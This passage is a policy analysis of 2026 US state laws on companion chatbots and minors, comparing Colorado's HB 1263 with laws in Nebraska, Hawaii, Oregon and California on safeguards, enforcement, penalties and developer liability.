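The House text did not define "technically feasible", so either reading was possible. It also required "technically feasible measures" without saying *all* such measures. Healthier Colorado said that operators must "exhaust every effort available", which is more than the text required. An operator with a mediocre filter could argue that it had taken a feasible measure, even if a much better filter existed. The state could respond by citing Mabrey's exchange with Bradley, which suggests that he meant the new phrase to be firmer.

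Montoya's concern is also practical, because the company knows what its system can do and the state has to find out, probably with the help of experts and internal records. In Hawaii, Google had called a duty to prevent content about suicide and self-harm "not technically feasible". But it added that its products do not respond when they identify a prompt or output that breaks the rules, so it could evidently take some measures.

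Smaller companies might use the phrase differently. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model could argue, as Aidgentic did in Hawaii, that it cannot guarantee what the model produces. The Colorado House text did not specify whether feasibility depends on what the operator can do or what the model's developer can do.

The supporters probably have the better reading of the phrase, but Montoya was right that it leaves companies room to argue. Legislators could have removed much of that room by defining the phrase, for example as requiring operators to use the most effective safeguards available, regardless of cost.

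It is also unclear which duties the phrase "technically feasible" now qualifies. In the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, it applies to emotional dependence as well as sexual content. Either the Senate extended the standard on the floor, or the summary combined two duties in one sentence.

### From the first hearing to the governor's signature

Camacho and Mabrey, both Democrats from Denver, introduced HB 1263 on 19 February. Their Senate co-sponsors were Iman Jodeh, a Democrat, and John Carson, a Republican.

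The main disagreement at the hearings was among people who wanted to protect children from chatbots. When the House Business Affairs and Labor Committee met on 26 March, the first five witnesses all opposed the bill, including Montoya and two representatives of the advocacy group Blue Rising. The National Parents Union also opposed it. The Colorado PTA, an organisation of parents and teachers, supported it, as did Healthier Colorado and the Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault. The attorney general's department, the state's bankers and its hospitals wanted changes. The committee adopted four amendments and advanced the bill by 10 votes to 3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing.

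On 20 April the full House adopted four more amendments, including the one with "technically feasible". It rejected several others, at least three of which would have given minors more protection:

- Bradley wanted to ban "grooming behavior", which the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.011* (2026) defined as a pattern of interaction that builds a minor's trust in order to increase dependence. Its examples included encouraging secrecy, escalating intimacy and "mirroring emotional language".
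- Representative Richardson wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging minors to withhold information from a parent or trusted adult, in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.015* (2026).
- Richardson also proposed the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1263_L.016* (2026), a ban on using minors' conversations for targeted advertising, profiling or any other commercial purpose.

Richardson's rule on secrets would have been easier to enforce than the rule on emotional dependence. A court can tell from a transcript whether a chatbot urged a child to hide something from her mother. Bradley's definition would have been harder to apply, because even a reply such as "that sounds really painful" mirrors emotional language, and the state would have had to prove that the purpose was to increase dependence. Mabrey said he was willing to discuss the grooming language when the bill reached the Senate.

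The data amendment might have affected companies that make money from advertising, including Google, which had asked Hawaii the month before to define targeted advertising narrowly. But nothing in the record connects Google with the Colorado amendment's defeat. The House passed the bill the next day, 40 to 24.

The bill reached the Senate on 4 May and had its hearing the next day. The Colorado General Assembly's record lists ten witnesses against it, eight in favour and two asking for amendments. Montoya testified again, as did Laura Marquez-Garrett of the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that had brought the Peralta family's lawsuit, and two representatives of Mothers Against Media Addiction. All four opposed the bill.

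The committee still approved the bill 5-0, after adopting the two amendments from its Senate sponsors. One of these also changed when an operator would be considered to know a user's age. An operator could not "willfully disregard clear and convincing information" that a user was a minor, and its own estimate of a user's age would count as knowledge. If the operator estimated that a user was 15, it would have to act on that estimate even if she had claimed to be 20.

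On the Senate floor, Kyle Mullica, a Democrat whose district includes Montoya's home, cited Juliana's death in arguing for a stricter rule on sexual content. His amendment required a chatbot to shut down any conversation that turned sexually explicit. According to the Miami Herald, it applied even when the chatbot produced such content without being asked.

The Senate adopted the amendment, but the official summary describes a narrower duty, a protocol to "stop engaging in response to a user prompt" about sexual conduct with a minor. Montoya had said that her daughter started none of the sexual conversations on Character.AI. If the law requires a chatbot to stop only when the user raises the subject, it would not cover conversations like those, and the family would have to rely on the general rule about technically feasible measures. The summary may have left out the other half of Mullica's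 amendment.

Mullica also voted for an unsuccessful amendment meant to address Montoya's objection to the phrase "technically feasible". It was presumably L.025, the only one of five Senate floor amendments that the official record marks as lost.

In a statement on 10 May, Montoya said the bill, even with Mullica's amendment, would write "widely gaping loopholes" into law, and she called for a veto. Mullica said he was sorry she felt that way and that there was more work to do, but that legislators could not "sit idly by". The Senate passed the bill 24-11 on 11 May, with members of both parties on each side. On 12 May the House accepted the Senate's changes 48-16 and passed the final version 42-22.

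Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May. Jodeh called it a "first step", according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. Healthier Colorado, by contrast, said the state now had the strongest law of its kind in the country. It cited the law's duties on sexual content and emotional dependence, its ban on reward schemes and its lack of an overall cap on penalties. The group's policy manager, Alexis Alltop, said Colorado had waited a decade to recognise the harm from social media and should not repeat the mistake.

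Colorado's law requires more than Nebraska's or Hawaii's on some points, such as estimating users' ages, and its list of duties can reasonably be called one of the strongest. But California's chatbot law lets people who are harmed sue, while Colorado's bill did not. Calling Colorado's whole law the strongest means treating the right to sue as less important, which many of the bill's opponents would not accept.

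### Montoya's charge about technology companies

Montoya said technology companies had "undoubtedly" written the bill "behind the scenes". The news report of her statement does not name a company or cite any document.

The committee records list no AI company as a witness at either hearing, but that doesn't rule out private lobbying. Lobbying disclosures could help show whether Google had people working on HB 1263. There is better evidence of outside involvement by Healthier Colorado, which the Denver Gazette reported had "helped shape the proposal".

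Senator Marc Snyder said that AI companies helped draft another Colorado law, on sexual images made with AI, according to KRDO's *New law cracking down on AI revenge porn* (2025). He added that they were neutral on the bill overall. The law doesn't let victims sue the provider of the technology used to make an image. Snyder did not name the companies in KRDO's account, so his statement shows only that Montoya's suspicion was plausible.

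The introduced text of HB 1263 shares two details with Google's Hawaii testimony of 10 February, a more specific clue to Google's possible role. Google mentioned tools for parents of children under 13, an age that did not appear in Hawaii's bill but did appear in HB 1263, which Colorado legislators introduced nine days later. Google also set out a clause on parental tools that included the words "as appropriate based on relevant risks". Colorado's clause for teenagers had the same words, with a comma added.

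Google was therefore probably familiar with the draft behind Colorado's bill, or with another bill based on it. The match does not show that Google wrote that draft or gave it to Camacho and Mabrey. The words about relevant risks may have been in Hawaii's bill before Google repeated them.

Whoever supplied the first draft did not control the later amendments. The House removed the words about relevant risks and a clause protecting companies that develop the models other businesses use to build chatbots. But the Senate committee restored part of the exemption for chatbots inside other products, which Google had wanted in Hawaii.

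### Free speech and the case for narrower rules

A court might strike down some stricter rules. The office of Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, explained this risk in its 10 February testimony on SB 3001 (in the file headed by the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs).

Its first concern was the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content is presumptively unconstitutional, and a state usually has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. States have more freedom to keep sexual material from children. The office cited *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for access to sexually explicit material.

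The office therefore thought Hawaii's rules against sexually explicit images, and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct, were less open to challenge, partly because the bill defined sexually explicit conduct. The office was more worried about the rules against claims of being human, "statements that simulate emotional dependence" and romantic innuendo, because those rules depend on what the chatbot says and are not limited to explicit material.

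The other concern was vagueness. A law can violate the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process if companies cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. The bill did not define "emotional dependence" or "innuendo." The office therefore recommended replacing the whole group of rules with the narrower rule on crisis help that Hawaii's senators adopted in their first draft.

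Colorado's legislators kept very similar rules and added "companionship" and "isolation from real-world supports", but defined neither term in the House text or the committee amendments. If the Hawaii office is right, Colorado's law is more open to a legal challenge. Colorado's legislators also added a clause under which nothing in the law authorises content moderation that conflicts with the US Constitution. The clause might encourage a court to read the duties narrowly, but it does not help operators work out which friendly remarks are forbidden.

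These arguments depend on a chatbot's output being protected speech, or on restrictions on it interfering with someone's right to speak or listen. The federal judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to accept that at an early stage, so an operator could not be sure that another court would.

The warning applies to some of Montoya's demands more than others. A firm, clearly defined ban on sexually explicit exchanges with children is the kind of strict rule most likely to survive. A flat ban on companionship would be much riskier, because operators might block a great deal of harmless conversation to protect themselves. Legislators would be safer there regulating how a product works, for example by limiting reward schemes or letting users turn off its memory.

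### The evidence on whether the safeguards work

The campaign for HB 1263 offered evidence that young people need protection, but little evidence that the bill's safeguards would protect them. Healthier Colorado's *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor’s Desk* (2026) cites a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open*. By the group's account, the study found that millions of young Americans had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and that more than 40% of them had never been directed by a chatbot to professional help or crisis resources.

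That figure suggests that referrals are far from universal. It doesn't show how many of these people needed one, since mental health advice can include how to calm down before an exam. It also doesn't show whether the people who got a referral used it or were safer afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often a chatbot recognises a person in danger and whether that person then contacts the service. They could not ethically withhold help from some users as a comparison, but they could compare different kinds of referral, such as a phone number and a button that starts a call.

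The case for notices is even weaker. A notice can correct a false belief that the chatbot is human, but people who download a companion app generally know it isn't. The app Juliana used openly offered AI characters. A child can become attached to a character while knowing it is AI, and a notice would not obviously change that.

Three-hour reminders are also limited because they apply only to continuous conversations. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes, five times a day, would spend more than three hours with it but see only the notices at the start. An experiment could test whether this matters by randomly giving users a permanent label, hourly reminders or a prompt to take a break, then comparing how long they stay and how they feel some weeks later.

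Safeguards that apply only to minors also depend on recognising which users are minors. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a paper on how chatbots restrict access by age, points out that companies' policies typically forbid children to use their services but take effect only when the company actually knows a user's age. Colorado addresses this problem by requiring operators to estimate users' ages. If the attorney general also asks operators for their error rates, the reports due from July 2027 could show how many children the estimates miss.

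## Who can enforce the laws, and against whom

In Nebraska, Hawaii and Colorado, only the state can take an operator to court for breaking the state's chatbot law. In Oregon and Washington, people who are harmed can sue under the law themselves.

A state usually asks for civil penalties, which the operator pays to the state, and for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. People who sue on their own behalf usually seek damages, which they keep. Some laws allow statutory damages, a fixed sum for each violation, so that claimants don't have to prove the amount of their losses.

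| | Who may sue | Penalty or damages | Cap | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska (LB 525) | Attorney general | At least $1,000 per violation, plus actual damages | $500,000 in penalties per operator | 1 July 2027 |
| Hawaii (Act 248) | The state | No figure in the Act | None in the Act | 14 July 2026 |
| Colorado (HB 1263) | Attorney general | Probably up to $20,000 per violation | Probably none | 1 January 2027 |
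| Oregon (SB 1546) | Anyone the violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington (HB 2225) | Individuals, through the Consumer Protection Act | Unclear | Unclear | 1 January 2027 |

The Nebraska Legislature let the attorney general sue on behalf of a person harmed by a violation and recover that person's actual damages. A family could therefore get money under the law only if the attorney general chose to bring their case. The chatbot half of the bill gives operators no time to fix a violation before being sued, although the farm-data half gives companies 45 days to correct some violations.

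By contrast, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) lets a person sue after suffering a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact". The attorney general has no role in enforcing it, according to *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a guide by the law firm Miller Nash. So nobody can use the law against a dangerous chatbot until it has hurt someone. A court may make the operator pay a successful claimant's legal fees. Otherwise, few people would hire a lawyer for a $1,000 claim.

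The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) is the source for the claim that Washington allows private suits. It lists statutory damages for California and Washington but not for Oregon, whose law plainly provides them. The Forum may have confused Oregon with neighbouring Washington, so its statement about Washington is not safe to rely on.

The Hawaii State Legislature made any violation of Act 248 an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's general consumer law. The size of the penalty depends on that law.

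### Colorado's penalty

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The House raised this to $5,000 and made each unlawful chatbot output a separate violation, according to the bill-tracking site BillSponsor. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff still used the $5,000 figure on 4 May, but their final note in July mentions no penalty.

Supporters of the bill gave conflicting figures too. On 13 May, the day after the final vote, Healthier Colorado (2026) put the penalty at $1,000. When the governor signed the bill on 29 May, Healthier Colorado said it was $20,000.

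The most likely explanation is that senators deleted the bill's own penalty, so the general penalty in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act applies instead. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) places the chatbot law in part 17 of that Act. Another new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, deals mainly with automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, but it also sets the enforcement rules for all of part 17, under which every violation is a deceptive trade practice. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation.

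If senators deleted the old penalty, they may also have deleted the rule that each output counts separately. Losing that rule could matter more than the size of the penalty, because a chatbot can produce hundreds of outputs in an evening.

SB 26-189 also gives some companies a grace period. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. But this applies to "a developer or deployer", the terms for companies that make or use decision-making software. The chatbot law regulates operators, so they might get no grace period. Legislators evidently didn't write the two laws as a pair, since both use the section number 6-1-1708.

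A private suit for breaking the chatbot law would probably fail. Under SB 26-189, part 17 creates no new private right of action. One sentence makes the attorney general's enforcement power exclusive for four listed sections, which don't include the chatbot section, but a later sentence treats that power as exclusive for all of part 17.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would let the attorney general demand the records behind an operator's annual report, and the operator would have 30 days to hand them over. The draft also clarifies the enacted duties, specifying that operators need only take "reasonable measures" against simulated emotional dependence and that their crisis protocols must still deal with repeated or severe warnings.

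### A violation affecting 500 children

Suppose an operator has no filter against sexual images, and its companion chatbot sends one explicit picture to each of 500 children in Oregon and 500 in Nebraska. To work out what the operator would owe, assume that:

- both laws are in force and cover the chatbot
- every child has an account, and the operator knows that they are all under 18
- each picture is one violation
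- every Oregon child can prove an injury worth less than $1,000, and all 500 sue and win
- Nebraska's attorney general sues once, wins, and gets the minimum penalty for each violation but no damages
- legal costs are left out.

In Oregon the operator owes 500 × $1,000, or $500,000, and the children receive it. In Nebraska the minimum penalty is also 500 × $1,000, which is exactly the cap, and the state treasurer receives it. The totals match only because of the assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows:

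| Change | Oregon | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Only 50 of the Oregon children sue | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Each child gets ten pictures, and each picture counts | $5 million | $500,000 |
| The missing filter counts as a single violation | $500,000 | $1,000 to $500,000 |
| Each child's injury is worth $4,000, and Nebraska also seeks damages | $2 million | $2.5 million |
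| Nebraska's attorney general doesn't sue | $500,000 | Nothing |

An operator could plausibly argue that it committed only one violation, because both laws require reasonable measures against such pictures and it failed only once to take them. In Oregon, each injured child could still claim $1,000. In Nebraska, the minimum would fall to $1,000, although the court could impose more.

Neither law defines a violation. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that if every message counts as a violation in Oregon, one user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars and a class action could reach tens of millions.

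Nebraska's cap prevents totals like that. A company that had already paid $500,000 might argue that Nebraska could never fine it again, because the cap is "per operator" and has no time limit. The state would reply that the cap applies to each case. $500,000 is trivial for a company that could pay $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal. In Colorado, the same 500 violations could cost up to $10 million, if the maximum is $20,000 per violation and each picture counts as one.

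### When another company supplied the model

Many businesses build chatbots on a model they rent from a larger company. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Chatbot laws* that all the state laws hold the chatbot's operator responsible, whichever company's model it uses.

Nebraska and Hawaii also expressly protect the model's developer. Hawaii's Act creates no liability for the developer when the violation comes from a system "developed by a third party". Nebraska's clause is similar but ends with the words "for such developer". Read literally, it protects a developer only if the third party built the chatbot on the developer's behalf. This is probably a drafting mistake, and it may make little difference, because both laws impose duties only on operators, not on companies that only supply a model.

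Google operates the Gemini app, so the developer clauses don't protect it there. But suppose a small company built a companion on one of Google's models, and the companion sent sexual messages to a child. Under the Nebraska and Hawaii laws, the state could pursue the small company but not Google.

In Hawaii, the state might not be able to pursue anybody when one company develops a companion and another offers it to the public. The Act defines an operator as a person who "develops and makes available" a companion. If a Honolulu business licensed a finished companion from a vendor and offered it under its own name, neither company would have done both. A court could avoid this result by treating any changes the business made as development, but a business that changed nothing would have a good defence.

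Oregon's law has no developer clause, and it counts anyone who controls a companion or makes it available as an operator. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*, a law firm's analysis, warns that this could include a hospital system, a university or a shop that licensed its chatbot from a vendor, although the law exempts software used solely for purposes such as customer service and education. A vendor that kept control of the companion might also be an operator. Google would have a better defence if it supplied only the model, because controlling a model isn't the same as controlling a companion that somebody else built on it.

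Colorado's House removed the developer clause from HB 1263, and the attorney general's draft rules would go further. The draft treats a company that develops a chatbot service as making it publicly available even if the company supplies it "to a third party through sale, licensing, or other means". Google would probably count as an operator if it sold a toy maker a ready-made chatbot. If it sold only access to a model, it could argue that a model isn't yet a chatbot service, a question the draft leaves open.

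Small businesses complain that the laws hold them responsible for a supplier's mistakes, as Aidgentic did in Hawaii. The complaint is fair when the flaw is in the underlying model, which a business can't retrain and may not be able to inspect. But the business can test the chatbot before launch, add its own filter, change suppliers or negotiate a contract that makes the supplier share the cost.

Colorado's draft rules list "choosing not to deploy" a chatbot among the alternatives the attorney general would consider when judging whether an operator took technically feasible measures against sexual content. This comes close to Cynthia Montoya's demand that companies keep unsafe products off the shelves. The draft makes allowance for an operator's size and finances in estimating ages, but it lists no such allowance for sexual content.

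Legislators could instead divide responsibility between the software's developer and the business using it, as they did in SB 26-189 for unlawful discrimination involving automated decisions. Under that law, courts must allocate fault between the two, and the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. A similar rule for chatbots would leave Google responsible for defects in its model and the small business responsible for its own choices. It would also make cases slower and more expensive, because the two companies would blame each other.

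### The argument over private suits

Supporters of private suits doubt that attorneys general can enforce the laws alone. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that an attorney general may not have enough staff and in many states has to ask for money.

The Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected HB 1263 to give the Department of Law only minimal extra work, collecting and publishing reports, and legislators gave the department no extra money for it. For SB 26-189, legislators provided $46,190 and less than half of one full-time job, too little to pay for much of a lawsuit against Google.

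Businesses have long argued that private suits encourage excessive or frivolous litigation. PYMNTS compared Oregon's law with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue over the use of data such as fingerprints and has led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. With $1,000 at stake for each violation, a company might settle a weak case because losing a class action would cost far more. Oregon requires an injury, which should exclude someone who only missed a reminder, but "injury in fact" is broad, and courts will have to decide how much distress qualifies.

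An attorney general can win far more than most families could. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties, 750 times Nebraska's cap, for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection laws. Hawaii's legislature cited the case in the findings of its Act.

Miller (2026), in *Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines*, found that Republican-led states were relying on attorneys general to enforce the laws, while Democrats favoured consumer lawsuits. Hawaii and Colorado are exceptions, because Democrats introduced the bills there but both states left enforcement to officials. In Hawaii, Google had objected to private suits.

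The case for letting both attorneys general and injured families enforce these laws is stronger than the case for letting only one of them do so. An attorney general can act before a chatbot hurts anyone, whereas Oregon's law lets families sue only after an injury. Nebraska's chatbot law doesn't let families sue at all, so they can't enforce it themselves when the attorney general is too busy or isn't interested. Oregon's injury requirement and a cap on damages for minor violations could limit the risk of excessive claims.

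### Negligence and product liability

Families can still sue under older law for negligence (failing to take reasonable care) or product liability, which holds companies responsible for harm caused by defective products. Megan Garcia brought a product-liability claim when she alleged that Google had made a component of a defective product. None of the Nebraska, Hawaii, Colorado or Oregon provisions would clearly stop a similar case.

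Hawaii's Act makes its duties and remedies "cumulative" to those under other laws and does not relieve an operator of any other duty, so a family there could still bring a negligence claim. But the Act provides that nothing in it shall be interpreted "to support a private right of action under any other law". A lawyer might normally use the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. A Hawaii operator could argue that this clause forbids doing so, and that the family must prove carelessness without relying on the Act.

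The family's lawyer could reply that the legislature meant only to stop people from suing under other consumer statutes, such as the one on unfair or deceptive practices. That reading fits better with the cumulative clause, but "any other law" is broad enough to leave the family at some risk.

Colorado gives claimants clearer protection. SB 26-189 preserves existing remedies throughout part 17 and explicitly mentions product liability. Complying with part 17 is also no defence to breaking another law. An operator could still tell a jury that it followed every rule, and that might persuade the jury, but it would not defeat the claim by itself. Oregon's law also preserves an operator's other legal obligations, so an injured user could both claim statutory damages and sue for negligence.

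Nebraska's chatbot provisions specify that they create no private right of action, but they don't mention older law or expressly abolish rights that people already have. Legislators made the attorney general's action the "exclusive remedy" for violations of the farm-data half of the bill but left those words out of the chatbot half, so a court would have little reason to think they meant to end ordinary lawsuits over chatbots.

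The developer clauses are limited in the same way. Under them, the chatbot laws create no liability for a model's developer, but the developer can still be liable under other law. Google couldn't use either clause to defeat a claim that it had supplied a defective component. The family would still have to prove that the defect existed and caused the harm, which is much harder than proving that an operator sent a child an explicit picture.

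### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, only one of the five laws, Hawaii's, was in force. It had been in force for less than five months, too little time for a contested case to finish, and operators there don't have to file annual reports until 2028.

Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report to legislators on the cases he has brought under part 17 and the grace periods he has offered. But the required figures cover "developers and deployers", so he might not have to count cases against chatbot operators.

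## California's stricter law and the federal proposals

California has gone further than any of these five states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, along with other bills on children's use of the internet (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The Secretary of State filed it that day as Chapter 190 of the 2026 statutes (CalMatters Digital Democracy, 2026). The law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025.

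### Adam Raine and the veto of AB 1064

Adam wanted to become a doctor, according to a letter to other legislators from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025). He started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework, and over several months his questions became more personal. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. OpenAI later announced controls that let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts if the system detects acute distress.

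Juliana Peralta used an app built around characters, but Adam used a general assistant, so a law limited to products sold as companions might not have covered his case.

California's legislature had already passed a strict bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in September 2025. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms that included encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. That test is very hard to pass because a company can make such replies rare but cannot rule them out.

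Newsom vetoed the bill in October, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He signed Padilla's milder SB 243 instead and promised to work on another bill in 2026. Bauer-Kahan blamed industry lobbying for the veto. Her office complained in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that OpenAI had announced erotica for verified adults less than a day after the veto.

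### The ballot measure

Californians can also make law by voting on a ballot measure. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, jointly proposed one called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It covered age checks, risk assessments, harmful content, privacy, audits and enforcement.

In an open letter of 18 March titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", other child-safety groups objected to the measure and to OpenAI's part in writing it. The advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. Business groups also wanted the legislature to handle the subject. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations that ballot proposals would have limited the legislature's role.

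Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, but legislators used its framework. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that SB 1119 and an identical bill, AB 2023, sought to build on that framework. OpenAI's influence on the structure of California's law can therefore be traced to a public proposal that carried its name, while Google's role in the Nebraska bill has to be inferred from matching phrases.

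### Who counts as a child

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. It excludes customer-service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, but has no general exemption for a chatbot inside another product.

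Two Assembly committees described general assistants differently. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) contrasted companion apps with "general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Gemini". Two weeks later, the privacy committee wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. The definition depends on what a system can do, so the privacy committee's reading fits it better.

Operators can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections for children. The first option relies on the Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed among the bills he signed in October 2025. Like Colorado's age-signal law, the Act has a device's operating system send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The Act treats an app that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range.

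A chatbot on a website may get no signal of the user's age. Its operator must then have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. According to Eichen and Leong, the attorney general's proposed rules under that law would accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not the user's word.

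This deals with two weaknesses in the Nebraska and Hawaii laws. A 13-year-old would not be treated as an adult just for typing a false birth date, and a child could not lose the protections by using a chatbot as a guest. But an operator that doesn't check ages must keep the default limits on every user unless it actually knows the person is an adult, so an adult who wants to chat for three hours may have to prove her age.

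An operator can also avoid most of the law's requirements by excluding children, but it must then check users' ages and publicly describe how it does so. Character.AI had already announced a ban on users under 18. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 partly to keep chatbots open to teenagers, but his new law still gives companies some reason to exclude them.

### Limits that only a parent can change

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It must also limit each session to one hour and each child's total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's.

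Hawaii's Act, with the clause Google proposed, only requires operators to offer tools for managing screen time. Those tools would not have helped parents like Juliana's, who did not know about her account. Under SB 1119, the time limits would apply to a child in her position without any action by her parents, as long as the operator identified her as a child or gave all users the same protections. She could still switch to another company's app after reaching the two-hour daily limit, because it covers only chatbots under one operator's control.

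Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to children that it is sentient, expressing romantic interest in them, flattering them excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support or helping them hide their use of it from their parents. The last requirement is similar to the amendment on secrets that Colorado's House rejected.

The final law's crisis rules are less strict than those in the June version of the bill, which required operators to notify parents with linked accounts within 12 hours of any substantial risk of serious harm. Under the final law, an operator that concludes a child faces a credible, imminent risk of suicide or self-harm can either alert a linked parent or offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line without telling the parent. The law does require operators to keep the relevant conversations, which would help a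 family in court, for at least three years after they notify a parent or learn that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chatbot.

### Risk assessments, audits and advertising

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, describe its tests and take reasonable steps to reduce any risks it finds. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination.

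An outside auditor must then check whether the operator complies. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for a chatbot released after that, with further audits every two years. The attorney general and the public receive summaries, and the attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause". Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need audits until 2032. The delay spares startups a large expense, but a small company's companion app may be more dangerous to a lonely teenager than a large company's assistant.

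SB 1119 forbids "cross-context behavioral advertising" to children, a term from California privacy law for advertising based mainly on what people do on other companies' sites and apps. In Hawaii, Google had wanted a definition that left out advertising based on activity on an operator's own services. California's term has a similar exclusion, but the bill removes much of it by also forbidding operators to target advertising at children using personal information from their chats, or to sell that information. An operator can still advertise running shoes to a child who has just expressed interest in buying some.

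The table sets SB 1119 beside the two enacted laws that grew out of bills Google supported.

| | Nebraska (LB 525) | Hawaii (Act 248) | California (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that primarily simulate human conversation | Those designed to simulate a relationship in three specified ways | Those capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship |
| Chatbot inside another product | Exempt if the other product is not a conversational AI service | No exemption | No general exemption |
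| Knowing who is a child | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Determine every user's age, or protect everyone |
| Parents | Tools for managing settings | Tools for screen time and account settings | Strict defaults that only a parent can change |
| Advertising to children | No rule | No rule | No targeting based on chats |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every two years for large operators |
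| Penalties | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator | No figure in the Act | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Suits by families | Not under this law | Not under this law | For actual harm from some violations |

If 500 children each received an explicit picture, California could seek up to $2.5 million if the operator was negligent and up to $7.5 million if it acted intentionally. Nebraska could seek at most $500,000 in penalties.

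California's new law, SB 1119, is less strict than Nebraska's on at least one point. Nebraska forbids rewards at unpredictable intervals, and SB 1119 does not, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, asked for such a ban.

SB 1119 also limits families' ability to sue. SB 243 lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, but SB 1119 repeals that law's special duties to minors, including the one on sexually explicit images. Under SB 1119, a child must prove actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue under it over a missing audit or the sale of a child's personal information.

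The repeal also seems to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. Until then, California operators may have no duty under either law to remind users they know are minors to take a break, or to keep explicit images from them. SB 243's crisis protocol, which covers users of all ages, remains in force during the gap.

### What the trade associations asked for

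Google does not appear in the lists of supporters and opponents that legislative staff compiled in April and July, but two associations that count it as a member do. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, as did the state chamber of commerce and several other business groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* also lists the Children's Advocacy Institute as an opponent, but because it wanted stronger rules against emotional manipulation. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if legislators strengthened it.

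The business coalition called the bill "an important step in the right direction", and some of its requests are easy to trace in the enacted law. It objected that the bill's definition of harm was vague, and recommended referring to "privacy rights protected by state or federal law" and to discrimination that violates those laws. A Senate analysis from April suggested amendments "in response to the above concerns", and the enacted definition contains the coalition's privacy phrase word for word. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the Hawaii file, where committees adopted Google's requests without crediting anyone.

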